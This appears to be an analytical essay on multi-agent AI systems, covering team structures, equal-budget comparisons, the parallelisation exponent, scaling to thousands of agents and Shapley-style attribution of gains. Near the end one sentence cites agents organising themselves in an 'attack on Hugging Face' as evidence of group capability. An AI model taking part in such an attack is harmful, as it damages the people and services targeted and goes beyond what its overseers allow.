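Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compare a single agent with four kinds of team, which differ in who can send information to whom:

- In independent attempts, each agent does the whole task without contact with the others. Information moves only at the end, when a program or another model picks or combines the outputs.
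- A planner with workers divides the task, sends each worker a part and merges the results. A worker's discovery reaches another worker only if the planner passes it on.
- Peers have no manager. They message each other or post to a shared log, and any agent can act on what it reads there.
- Mixed forms combine these, for example by letting a planner's workers message each other directly.

Agents can also affect each other through shared files. If one worker changes a function that another worker's code uses, the second worker's tests may start failing even though neither has sent a message.

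A planner with ten workers has ten communication links, while ten peers who all write to each other have 45. A shared log saves the peers from writing to each other separately, but every agent still uses tokens to read it.

### What a team adds and what it costs

Suppose a task requires reading ten reports of 50,000 tokens each. A single agent ends up with 500,000 tokens in its context, and each new token takes more compute as the context grows. Ten workers can read one report each and send the planner summaries of 2,000 tokens, so the planner reads only 20,000. But the planner doesn't see whatever the summaries leave out, and may miss a contradiction between two reports that no single worker could notice.

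Cursor, which makes programming tools, says the main reason to separate planners from workers is to keep contexts small, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. A lone agent on a long job has to track both the overall goal and the current detail, which may be why such agents drift.

Agents in different roles can also use different models. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) tested this on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code they can't read. The lead agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and its workers on Luna, a much cheaper model. When the workers only explored the program and planned, the team achieved 47.5% of an all-Sol team's improvement for 13.9% of the extra cost. When the workers wrote the code, the team did worse than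 Sol alone.

Kim and colleagues tested models from three companies on a web research benchmark. For all three, strong workers with a weak planner did better than weak workers with a strong planner, so the planner isn't always the only agent that needs a strong model.

Another possible benefit is independent checking. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, single agents omitted information they had already established in 16–25% of cases, compared with 8% for teams with a planner. Cursor gave one reviewer the worker's full transcript, another only the output and a third only the codebase. No reviewer caught everything, but together they were more reliable.

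Working in teams takes extra turns. Kim and colleagues' single agents needed an average of 7.2 turns per task, while teams of peers needed 26.1, teams of planners and workers 27.7, and teams that mixed the two forms 44.3. Some of those turns only repeat work. In PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, a single agent can make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the item. A team with a planner assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

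Errors can also spread from agent to agent. Kim and colleagues report that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and teams with a planner 4.4-fold. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Teams of independent agents failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%, a ratio of about 1.2.

### Are team gains just inference gains?

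Teams of agents usually use more tokens than a single agent, so a higher score may come from inference compute that one agent could have used equally well. The best-known evidence for this is Anthropic's 2025 report on its research system, in which a lead agent sends several workers to search the web. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Anthropic wrote that such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem.

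In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding two other factors, which The Decoder lists as tool use and the choice of model, raised this to 95%.

The 80% figure for tokens and the team's 90.2% gain come from different tests, so they don't show that tokens account for 80% of that gain. The 90.2% is also a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 40% to 76% or from 10% to 19%. And a correlation between tokens and performance can't separate the effect of tokens from that of organisation if the runs that used the most tokens also had the most agents.

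According to the report, multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. Single agents use about four times as many as chats, according to Anthropic's text as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*, so the team used roughly four times as many tokens as a single agent. This is consistent with Samway and colleagues' finding that teams cost three to seven times as much as one agent.

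Later work by Anthropic, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), supports the objection in part. According to the summary in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), coordinating agents found more software vulnerabilities than independent ones, but they also used more tokens and searched more widely. Within the area that both searched, the two groups used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability.

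However, a single agent may not be able to use the extra tokens well. In AISI's tests on Humanity's Last Exam, nearly all agents without feedback stopped because they kept submitting the same answer. Suppose an agent scores 40% with 1 million tokens and 41% with 4 million, while a team scores 60% with 4 million. The team needs the extra tokens, but 19 of the 20 points it gains depend on how it uses them.

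### Comparing at equal budgets

In an equal-budget comparison, one agent and a team use the same model and the same total inference compute. The team's total must include the planner's instructions, all messages and the tokens agents use to read them.

Researchers often match something easier to control than compute, such as the number of model calls, the number of actions or the hours each agent works. None of these guarantees equal compute. For example, calls with longer contexts use more compute, and an agent waiting for other agents uses time but few tokens.

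The single agent may also do better with several short runs than with one long one, as in AISI's experiments. If so, beating one long run doesn't by itself show that a team's members gain anything by communicating.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. With the same number of model calls, the team solved about two more of the 134 test tasks, a difference well within the noise (p = 0.80). In another setup, the team had two to three times the compute, and both scored 73.9%. This is good evidence against automatically adding a planner and a critic to an agent, but it covers only one benchmark and one kind of team.

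### Gains and losses by type of task

Kim and colleagues cover more ground. The current version of their study tests nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations (one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks). All configurations had the same prompts and tools. The table shows the single agent's average score and the relative change with two kinds of team:

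| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Planner with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| PlanCraft (planning) | 57% | −70% | −50% |

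Teams of peers did best on BrowseComp-Plus (+9%) and WorkBench (+6%). The average change across all benchmarks and team types was −0.3%, but the results varied widely.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among workers. One can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and the planner then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before, so workers can do little in parallel.

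The independent agents did so badly partly because the final step only joined their outputs together, without the voting or checking that makes repeated attempts useful.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. In their regression, the effect of adding agents (on a logarithmic scale) is

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a raw score of about 45%. The rule agreed with 15 of 16 results on the two software benchmarks.

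This threshold is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be far from the estimate. When Kim and colleagues adjust for the fact that results from the same benchmark aren't independent, they treat the falling benefit as a directional pattern rather than a confirmed effect. The result that holds up best after this adjustment is that systems do better on tasks where the single agent does better, which would be true even if teams helped equally on every task.

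The effect of task type is also hard to separate from that of difficulty. Single agents already score well on PlanCraft, and its steps must happen in order, so either could explain why teams do worse on it. It seems plausible that teams help less as single agents improve, because fewer mistakes are left to fix, but six benchmarks are too few to establish the threshold at 45%.

The full regression explains 37% of the variation in performance among configurations left out of the fit (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the measures of coordination add very little when predicting absolute scores. The regression is better at ranking, and picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% by chance. But those configurations come from the same six benchmarks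 used to fit it, and predicting scores on an unfamiliar benchmark was difficult.

The budgets may also not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But they report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 13.6 for the mixed teams, with nearly the same success rate for both. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the mixed teams used almost five times as many tokens. If so, the losses on PlanCraft are even stronger evidence against teams, and part of the gain on financial analysis could come from extra inference compute.

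### Teams that share verified progress

In a paper released on 17 September 2026, Park and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley gave identical agents the same task and a shared directory, with no manager or assigned roles. Each agent had to claim a distinct approach and post its findings to a common log. It could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and then had to keep some variation of its own.

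They compared teams with the best result from the same number of independent agents:

| Task | Agents | Team | Best independent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (games with unexplained rules) | 5 | 8.0% of games solved | 2.2% |
| Packing irregular pieces into a rectangle, 3 hours | 3 per team | score of 0.945 | 0.883 |
| Compressing a digit classifier, 96 hours | 4 | 1,957 bytes | 3,160 bytes |
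| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2 | 60.7% of tasks solved | 62.4% |

The packing comparison used 20 teams of three and 60 single agents, so both sides had the same number of agent-hours. On the classifier, the team also beat the best known human solution, which was 2,461 bytes long.

On ARC-AGI-3, the teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. To match a team of five, Park and colleagues would have needed 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. This comparison is better evidence than the raw scores that organisation improves performance, though all of the team's solutions came from four of the 25 games.

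In a stricter test on two of those games, one agent got the same total number of actions as a team of five. On one game, the team succeeded in 15% of trials and the single agent in none. On the other, LP85, the team succeeded in 65% of trials, while the single agent got stuck well before the end. But when five agents had to share the actions normally allowed to one, they did worse than one agent. Each agent apparently needs enough actions to explore before communication becomes useful.

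LP85 is also the game that none of 64 single agents solved at the normal budget. Zero successes in 64 attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.6%. Even at that rate, five independent agents would solve the game only about 21% of the time, so the team did do better. But at the same rate, 33 independent agents would solve it nearly 80% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the game is beyond a single agent. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on the benchmark.

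The proposed explanation is that agents can build on each other's verified progress. Suppose a task has three stages. Agent A needs 1, 8 and 2 hours for them, and agent B needs 7, 2 and 6. Working separately, A finishes first, after 11 hours. If each agent shares its result as soon as it completes a stage, the pair needs only 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 hours. In general, the team's time is the sum of the fastest times for each stage, which can't be longer than the time the fastest agent would take alone.

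This works only if the agents can check each stage. If they can check only the final result, there is effectively one stage, and sharing doesn't help. The advantage also shrinks if agents copy each other so closely that they all try the same thing next.

In the packing task, one agent proposed placing pieces where they would touch as many occupied squares as possible, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the description in the log and wrote a faster version. A third also counted contact with the walls of the box. Independent agents tried similar ideas but did not reach the same score.

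Terminal-Bench gives agents less reliable feedback while they work, which may explain why the team did no better there. The comparison also favoured the independent agents, because they were credited with whichever of their two results did better on the official tests, while the team could submit only one. With only two team trials, a difference of less than 2 points is weak evidence that either approach is better.

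*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar benefits on long tasks where a program scores each submission. The researchers gave agents running Qwen3.8-27B a shared forum. On a machine-learning task, a team of ten scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten independent agents was expected to score 69.1. With the same number of agents and the same working time, teams of ten did better than independent agents on eight of 12 tasks.

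On the machine-learning task, letting one agent work for 12 hours instead of six raised the average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while adding a second agent for the same six hours raised it by 5.4 points. Both options used 12 agent-hours, though not necessarily the same number of tokens. The result suggests that a second approach helped more than a longer session.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a planner that assigned all the work, the resulting teams did worse on three tasks than both the peers and the independent agents. Workers had to wait for the planner and could learn about each other's discoveries only through it.

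### Cursor's test

Cursor's rebuild of the database program SQLite in July 2026 is closer to ordinary software work. The company gave an old and a new version of its agent system the 835-page SQLite manual and asked them to write the database in the programming language Rust, without access to the original code, the tests or the internet. Both versions were run with the same combinations of models, so the main difference was how the agents were organised.

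After four hours, the new system had passed 73–85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one had passed 11–77%. All four configurations of the new system later reached 100%.

The old system's agents often made incompatible changes to the same code, known as merge conflicts. With Grok 4.5, they saved 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new system's agents, and produced around 70,000 conflicts. The new system produced fewer than 1,000. On the most contested file, conflicts fell from 7,771 to 47. Because the new system also made far fewer changes, these totals don't show whether each change was less likely to cause a conflict.

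In the old system, separate planners sometimes built the same feature in different ways without knowing it. In the new one, planners recorded decisions in shared documents that the code linked to, and a neutral agent resolved conflicts. With Opus 4.8 planning and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 doing the work, the old system's program took 19,013 lines to reach 97%, while the new system's reached 100% in 4,645 lines.

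The reported costs depend mostly on which models were used. The new system cost $1,339 with Opus and Composer and $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in every role. A Cursor chart reproduced by The Decoder shows a cost of $20,057 with Claude Fable 5 in every role. Workers used most of the tokens in every run, so a cheap worker model saved a lot of money. Composer is cheap but, according to The Decoder, scores about as well as GPT-5.5 on benchmarks. Its success as a worker therefore doesn't conflict with the failure of the weaker coding workers that Samway and colleagues used.

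Cursor's result shows that organisation can greatly affect performance with the same models. But Cursor ran the test itself, on a single task, and although the time was fixed at four hours, the runs could still use different numbers of tokens. Cursor also changed many things at once, so it's unclear which change helped most.

Cursor's planners may have done well, and Wang and colleagues' planner badly, because their tasks differed. A database has many parts that different agents can write, provided somebody keeps them compatible. Wang and colleagues' agents were all trying to improve one solution, so fast access to each other's discoveries probably mattered more.

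### Models trained to work together

Agent organisation also depends on training. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now trains some models in environments with other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to achieve objectives together. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said this was very difficult because earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

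This training uses training compute, but some of its benefit may appear only when agents work in a team. The same forum or planner could therefore hinder one model but help a later one. Kim and colleagues tested models released by 2025, so their results may underestimate what teams of newer models can do.

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents with collective rewards, reports more modest results. It compares a single agent with organisations of several sizes on 49 research and engineering tasks lasting up to 12 hours. The best organisation overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours, but the final differences were small. An organisation with eight hired agents finished slightly behind the single agent.

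Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, argues in his newsletter One Useful Thing that models can now largely organise themselves. He had expected companies to spend years designing structures for agents. He changed his mind partly because of OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had proved a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI divided the agents into groups and redirected them once, and its Codex tool passed the best ideas between groups. Within the groups, the agents decided what to share.

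This shows that agents can coordinate with little human direction. It doesn't show that their own arrangement is better than a designed one, or that the team was essential. Brown said of the same project, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent", and credited the model instead. In a smaller example of Mollick's, a little human guidance changed the organisation considerably. Codex used three agents when he asked it for ideas for a post, and 13 after he had sketched three teams in a few sentences. Mollick says he doesn't know how well self-organising agents handle long, routine work.

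Samway and colleagues found that the lead agent's instructions affect results. When the lead agent could continue working while its workers ran, and had only minimal instructions, it often acted on partial results or finished before the workers did. It scored about 6 points lower than when it had to wait. The difference disappeared when it was instructed to collect all the workers' reports first.

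The best use of workers also depended on the task. On ProgramBench, a lead agent that used workers only for planning did as well as one that used them throughout, at half the cost. On another benchmark, where the agents received an outline of the program and its tests, workers were most useful for writing code. A model that organises itself well would have to recognise this difference without instructions.

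*AutoSwarm* (2026) adds assigned responsibilities, requirements for accepting each contribution and reviews of the shared work. This raised pass rates on long command-line tasks by 10 to 15 points for three models. The paper compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one rule or show how much of the gain came from extra tokens.

Even the teams without managers relied on rules or tools that researchers had designed. Park and colleagues wrote the rules for claiming approaches and adopting results, and Wang and colleagues supplied the forum and the scoring program. Wang and colleagues' agents also developed useful habits of their own, such as tagging posts WIN or FAIL. On one task, after one agent began announcing its experiments before running them, 88% of its teammates did the same.

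## What happens as the number of agents grows

Adding agents can produce the same result sooner, or a result that one agent would never reach. These two effects are hard to tell apart. If a team finishes a job overnight and a single agent is still working on it a week later, the single agent may need another week or may never finish, and the only way to find out is to keep running it.

Speed is the better documented of the two gains. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng argues in *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster* that longer reasoning improves results but keeps the user waiting, whereas parallel agents can use the extra tokens at the same time. He expects that very large numbers of agents will be able to work together productively. The speedup depends on how much effort the team loses as it grows.

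### Speed and the parallelisation exponent

Economists describe this loss with a parallelisation exponent, λ. If n agents work n^λ times as fast as one, a job that takes one agent T hours takes the team T/n^λ hours. The team's total effort is n times that, or n^(1 − λ) × T agent-hours. The team loses no effort if λ = 1, and the extra agents don't speed up the job if λ = 0.

| Agents | λ = 0.5: speed, agent-hours | λ = 0.6: speed, agent-hours | λ = 0.7: speed, agent-hours |
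|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2×, 3.2× | 4×, 2.5× | 5×, 2× |
| 100 | 10×, 10× | 16×, 6.3× | 25×, 4× |
| 1,000 | 32×, 32× | 63×, 16× | 126×, 8× |
| 10,000 | 100×, 100× | 251×, 40× | 631×, 16× |

With λ = 0.6, 100 agents finish a 40-hour job in about two and a half hours, but use about 250 agent-hours. Doubling that speed would take more than three times as many agents.

The value of λ depends heavily on the task. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each hour of finding the answer. Ten agents searching independently find it nearly ten times as fast as one, so λ is close to 1. If every agent instead needs 100 hours to work through the same steps, ten independent agents also take 100 hours, and λ is 0. The agents can then finish sooner only by dividing the steps among themselves.

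Treating λ as the same for every team size is also an assumption. Suppose a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence and the rest splits perfectly. Ten agents are then 5.3 times as fast as one, which corresponds to λ = 0.72. A hundred agents are 9.2 times as fast as one, so λ is only 0.24 between 10 and 100 agents, and no team can be more than ten times as fast as a single agent. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. An exponent measured on small teams can therefore be much too high for large ones.

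### Ord's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

Toby Ord's 2026 post *Swarm Scaling* puts λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, according to Understanding AI. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes the main observation behind this, that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the lone agent, and because they run at the same time, the team could in theory finish in half the time. If four agents are twice as fast, 4^λ = 2 and λ is 0.5. If λ is 0.7, four agents would use 1.5 times as many tokens as one agent and be 2.6 times as fast.

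His data probably come from the charts in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the model's launch announcement. The charts cover three benchmarks and compare one agent with ultra, a setting that coordinates four agents by default. Two of them also include 16 agents. OpenAI simulated the waiting times from how its models behave in ordinary service, rather than timing the runs directly, and warns that real results may vary substantially. Comparing tokens avoids that problem but leaves out any time agents spend waiting for each other.

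"About twice" is also too imprecise for large extrapolations. λ is 0.58 if the true ratio of tokens is 1.8, and 0.43 if it is 2.2. The difference hardly matters for four agents, but 10,000 agents would work about 200 times as fast with the first value and about 50 times as fast with the second.

Ord also estimates that using ten times as many agents is worth as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. The gap widens with scale. At λ = 0.6, a thousand agents use a thousand times the tokens but do only as well as one agent with 63 times the tokens. A customer who isn't in a hurry should therefore prefer one long run, provided the agent can still make good use of the extra tokens.

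That may stop being true on very long jobs. Replying to a comment on his post, Ord agreed that the usual curves for single agents end before the context window is full. GPT-5.6 Sol has a 1-million-token context window, and beyond that the harness has to compress earlier material. Ord guesses that the single agent's curve then becomes somewhat shallower. At λ = 0.6, ten agents with 500,000 tokens each should match one agent with about 2 million, twice the context window. If the single agent does worse after compression than its earlier curve predicts, the team compares better than λ = 0.6 implies.

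Ord describes his range as very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because people who work on the same problem duplicate each other's efforts. The resemblance isn't a good reason to expect the same λ in larger teams, because economists usually apply λ to everyone doing research in a field, including rivals who make the same discovery independently, whereas Ord compares small teams on a shared task. Agents can pass on their notes in seconds, which people can't, but copies of one model are also more likely than people to have the same idea at the same time.

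### Ten agents, thirty and a hundred

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes test results for larger teams of agents. According to Understanding AI, going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement, and the gains after that were much smaller. After two hours, a team of 100 was far ahead of teams of 10 and 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

A constant λ would produce this pattern. At λ = 0.6, a task that takes 100 agents two hours takes 30 agents about four hours and 10 agents about eight. The task uses 200 agent-hours with 100 agents, about 124 with 30 and 80 with 10.

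The time the smaller teams needed to catch up would give an estimate of λ. If ten agents took six hours to match what 100 did in two, λ between those sizes would be 0.48, and if they took 12 hours, it would be 0.78. This works only while the large team is still improving, because once it has solved every task it can, the smaller teams will catch up whatever λ is.

In these tests, the extra 90 agents mostly saved time. The best evidence that teams can also solve tasks that single agents don't is still Park and colleagues' game LP85, which teams often solved and single agents never did. Understanding AI describes it as an open question whether that result extends beyond a few examples. If a single agent would never finish a task, λ is undefined because there is no single-agent time to compare with.

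### OpenAI's 10,000 agents

The largest published example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, announced in September 2026. Ramez Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that around 10,000 agents worked at once during an 88-hour run. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent.

Naam and Understanding AI both describe the Navier–Stokes problem as solved. It is one of the Millennium Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes of $1 million each. The institute requires a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance among mathematicians, so it can't award the prize before autumn 2028. Until mathematicians accept the proof, it is safer to call it a claimed solution.

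The source of the ideas is also uncertain. The introduction to Naam's post links to a VentureBeat report that OpenAI couldn't rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex, its programming tool. If it did, some of the credit belongs to that researcher, and the run is weaker evidence of what either the model or the team can do unaided.

Noam Brown's refusal to give multi-agent work even 10% of the credit makes sense, as Understanding AI suggests, if one agent would have found the proof eventually. If Ord's range for λ held for 10,000 agents, one agent would have needed between one and six years. The model would then deserve the credit for finding the proof, and the team of agents for finding it in 88 hours. In practice, nobody would let one agent run for six years, because a newer model would overtake it, so a large enough gain in speed can decide whether anyone gets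 the result.

But OpenAI has no evidence that it needed 10,000 agents for the Navier–Stokes result. Brown said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, and that OpenAI hadn't tried because such runs are so expensive. Ord estimates that 1,000 agents would have taken 12 to 18 days and used between a third and half as many agent-hours. That estimate could easily be wrong, because it is based on comparing one agent with four and applies the result to teams thousands of times larger.

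### Larger groups that do worse

Some groups of agents get worse as they grow, even though a positive λ implies that more agents always help at least a little. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* (in Croatian) describes a game that researchers from NTT Research and Harvard used to study such groups. Each agent sees only part of a national flag and guesses the country. The agents then share their guesses with a listener, with the whole group or with a manager that returns an opinion. The game ends when at least 85% of the agents agree for three rounds in a row, or when they run out of steps.

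Groups did best with 16 agents. Smaller groups didn't have enough evidence to agree on an answer. Larger ones split into opposing camps, whose members kept confirming each other's guesses.

Unlike independent voters, these agents influenced each other, so a hundred matching guesses could all come from a few early ones. Large camps are especially harmful under the game's ending rule, because any camp with more than 15% of the agents can block a decision. The optimum of 16 is therefore specific to this game and its rules. It is a useful warning for teams that have to agree on one answer, but weak evidence about teams that divide up a program, which don't need 85% of their agents to agree.

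In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number of agents in a software team from 1 to 32 on eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, and kept the roles, instructions and model the same. Total token use rose with every increase in team size. Tokens per agent fell until the team reached around eight agents on most tasks (six for a cinema booking system), then rose.

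A simple example produces the same shape. Suppose the work itself takes 640,000 tokens, and each pair of agents uses another 20,000 to coordinate.

| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640,000 | 640,000 |
| 4 | 760,000 | 190,000 |
| 8 | 1,200,000 | 150,000 |
| 16 | 3,040,000 | 190,000 |
| 32 | 10,560,000 | 330,000 |

The minimum at eight agents is closer to an estimate of the fastest team than of the team that uses the fewest tokens. One agent uses the fewest tokens in total, both in this example and in the study. If the agents share the tokens equally and write at the same speed, the job takes as long as one agent takes to write its share. Beyond eight agents, that share grows, so adding agents would slow the project and λ would be negative.

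Wu and colleagues caution that tokens per agent don't measure quality or completion time. Larger teams may also have built more elaborate applications. The study used one model, Kimi K2, and a fixed workflow, so a different organisation could have a different optimum. The researchers' own alternative, which sends most communication through a coordinator, used about as many tokens as existing systems and took longer to run.

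Cursor's experience suggests that better organisation can raise the limit. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin writes that the company's earlier team of agents built a web browser that worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software. That team made about 1,000 changes an hour, according to The Decoder, and an integrator agent resolved conflicts between them. The integrator created more bottlenecks than it removed. If every change had gone through it, it would have had 3.6 seconds for each, and adding worker agents would only have lengthened the queue. Cursor's later system reached 1,000 changes a second, but the company had to write its own version-control software to handle them.

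### Are the returns only logarithmic?

Naam accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but doubts that they help much with harder problems, where he argues the returns are logarithmic or worse. Logarithmic returns mean that each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, say five points on a benchmark. If returns are worse than that, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the gains may stop altogether.

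Power laws usually give larger gains than logarithmic returns, though not always by much. In Naam's examples, doubling the output takes four times the input if the exponent is 0.5, 32 times if it is 0.2 and 1,024 times if it is 0.1. He says the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic or sub-logarithmic returns. He therefore finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. Parallel agents can try many settings for a training run, but he doubts they are nearly as good at finding new concepts.

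Naam's logarithmic returns and Ord's power law can describe the same data, because speed can follow a power law in the number of agents while the score rises logarithmically. Suppose one agent's score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in tokens. If the power law's exponent, λ, is 0.6, ten agents are equivalent to one agent with about four times the tokens, so they add 6 points. A hundred agents add 12 points, and 10,000 add 24.

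The returns to adding agents therefore depend heavily on how they are measured. AISI found that the tokens a task needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would take to do it. If so, and if λ stays at 0.6 on longer tasks, 100 agents can do a task 16 times as long in the time one agent would take for the original. The length of task a team can complete in a fixed time then grows as a power law in the number of agents. Naam's more pessimistic case, in which the gains shrink or stop, requires λ itself to fall as the team grows.

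The gains from adding agents can also appear to shrink because benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, a limit that likewise distorts comparisons between small and large models. If each tenfold increase in agents multiplies the odds of success by four, a score of 50% with one agent rises to 80% with ten, 94% with 100 and 98.5% with 1,000. Most of the gain in score then comes from the first ten agents, as it did for Opus 5.5.

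OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the ceiling is only part of the explanation:

| Benchmark | One agent | Four agents | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating software vulnerabilities) | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

The team of four agents had the most room to improve on SEC-Bench Pro, but it removed the smallest share of failures there. This supports Naam's view, though four agents is only a small increase from one, and some of the remaining tasks may be too hard for the model no matter how many agents work on them.

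Many benchmark tasks are also too short to need a team. Suppose every agent must first spend ten minutes reading the instructions and existing code, and the rest of the work divides perfectly. Then 100 agents would finish a one-hour task less than six times as fast as one agent, but a 100-hour task about 86 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that the benefits of parallel work will grow as tasks get longer. Understanding AI adds that AI research consists largely of long tasks on which agents can check their progress as they work, so λ could be higher there than Ord's estimate.

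This weakens Naam's extrapolation more than his reading of the current results. One of his charts takes curves from experiments with far smaller teams and extends them to a billion agents. If those experiments used short tasks, the curves would flatten early even for agents that cooperate perfectly. Naam says he has less data than he would like and expects to revise his conclusions.

Training models to work together could also change the results. Clark expects returns to improve as developers learn how to make agents coordinate, and cites the way OpenAI's agents organised themselves in the attack on Hugging Face as a sign of what groups can already do. If training raised λ from 0.6 to 0.8, 100 agents would be 40 times as fast as one, instead of 16 times.

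It's unclear how much of this training GPT-5.6 Sol had, so Ord's estimate may or may not include its benefits. Better cooperation can reduce duplicated work and waiting, but it can't remove steps that depend on each other. Naam suggests that the structure of machine-learning problems may itself be the limit.

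## Measuring the three separately

Training models to cooperate might make large teams more worthwhile, but an evaluator can't tell whether it has from the score of one new model in one new team. The evaluator would also have to run the old model in that team, and each model alone, with the same total number of tokens in every run. A new release often combines a better model, a larger token budget and more agents, and its announcement gives only the final score.

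### Eight combinations

A factorial test runs every combination of the settings on the same tasks. Two models, two token budgets and two forms of organisation make eight combinations. In this invented example, the low budget is 1 million tokens per task, the high budget is 10 million, and the team has four agents. The team's budget covers all its agents together, as in any equal-budget comparison.

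| | Low budget, alone | High budget, alone | Low budget, team | High budget, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% | 18% | 33% |
| New model | 35% | 60% | 32% | 66% |

Going from the old system to the new one raises the score from 20% to 66%, a gain of 46 points. If the developer changes the model first, the score rises from 20% to 35%, so 15 points are credited to the model. If the developer changes it last, the score rises from 33% to 66%, and the model is credited with 33 points. These figures differ mainly because the new model makes better use of a large token budget. Working alone, it gains 25 points from the extra tokens, while the old model gains 10.

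Testing one change at a time doesn't avoid this problem. Added separately to the old system, the three changes are worth 15, 10 and −2 points, which add up to only half the full gain. Researchers often remove one improvement at a time from the finished system instead (an ablation). Here, this gives 33, 34 and 6 points, which add up to 73, far more than the full gain.

One way to divide the 46 points is to average over all possible orders:

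| Order of changes | Model | Budget | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, budget, team | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Model, team, budget | 15 | 34 | −3 |
| Budget, model, team | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| Budget, team, model | 33 | 10 | 3 |
| Team, model, budget | 14 | 34 | −2 |
| Team, budget, model | 33 | 15 | −2 |
| Average | 23.3 | 21.3 | 1.3 |

Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. The shares always add up to the whole gain and don't depend on the order in which the changes are made. In this example they also hardly depend on the scale. The model, budget and team get 51%, 46% and 3% of the credit when the gain is measured in percentage points, and 51%, 47% and 2% when it is measured in log-odds, the scale that Gundlach and colleagues used.

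The average gain of 1.3 points from using a team doesn't predict what a particular customer would gain. A customer who runs the new model alone would gain 6 points from a team on the high budget but lose 3 on the low budget, and no customer in the table would gain 1.3. The average also covers only these eight combinations, so it can't predict the effect of a 100-million-token budget or a third model. To decide what to change next, a customer should compare their current combination with the ones they could switch to.

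### Repeated runs on the same tasks

Agents often succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next, so with 100 tasks and one run of each, every score in the table has a standard error of up to 5 points. The difference between two scores has a standard error of up to 7 points, so a 6-point gain from the team could easily be luck.

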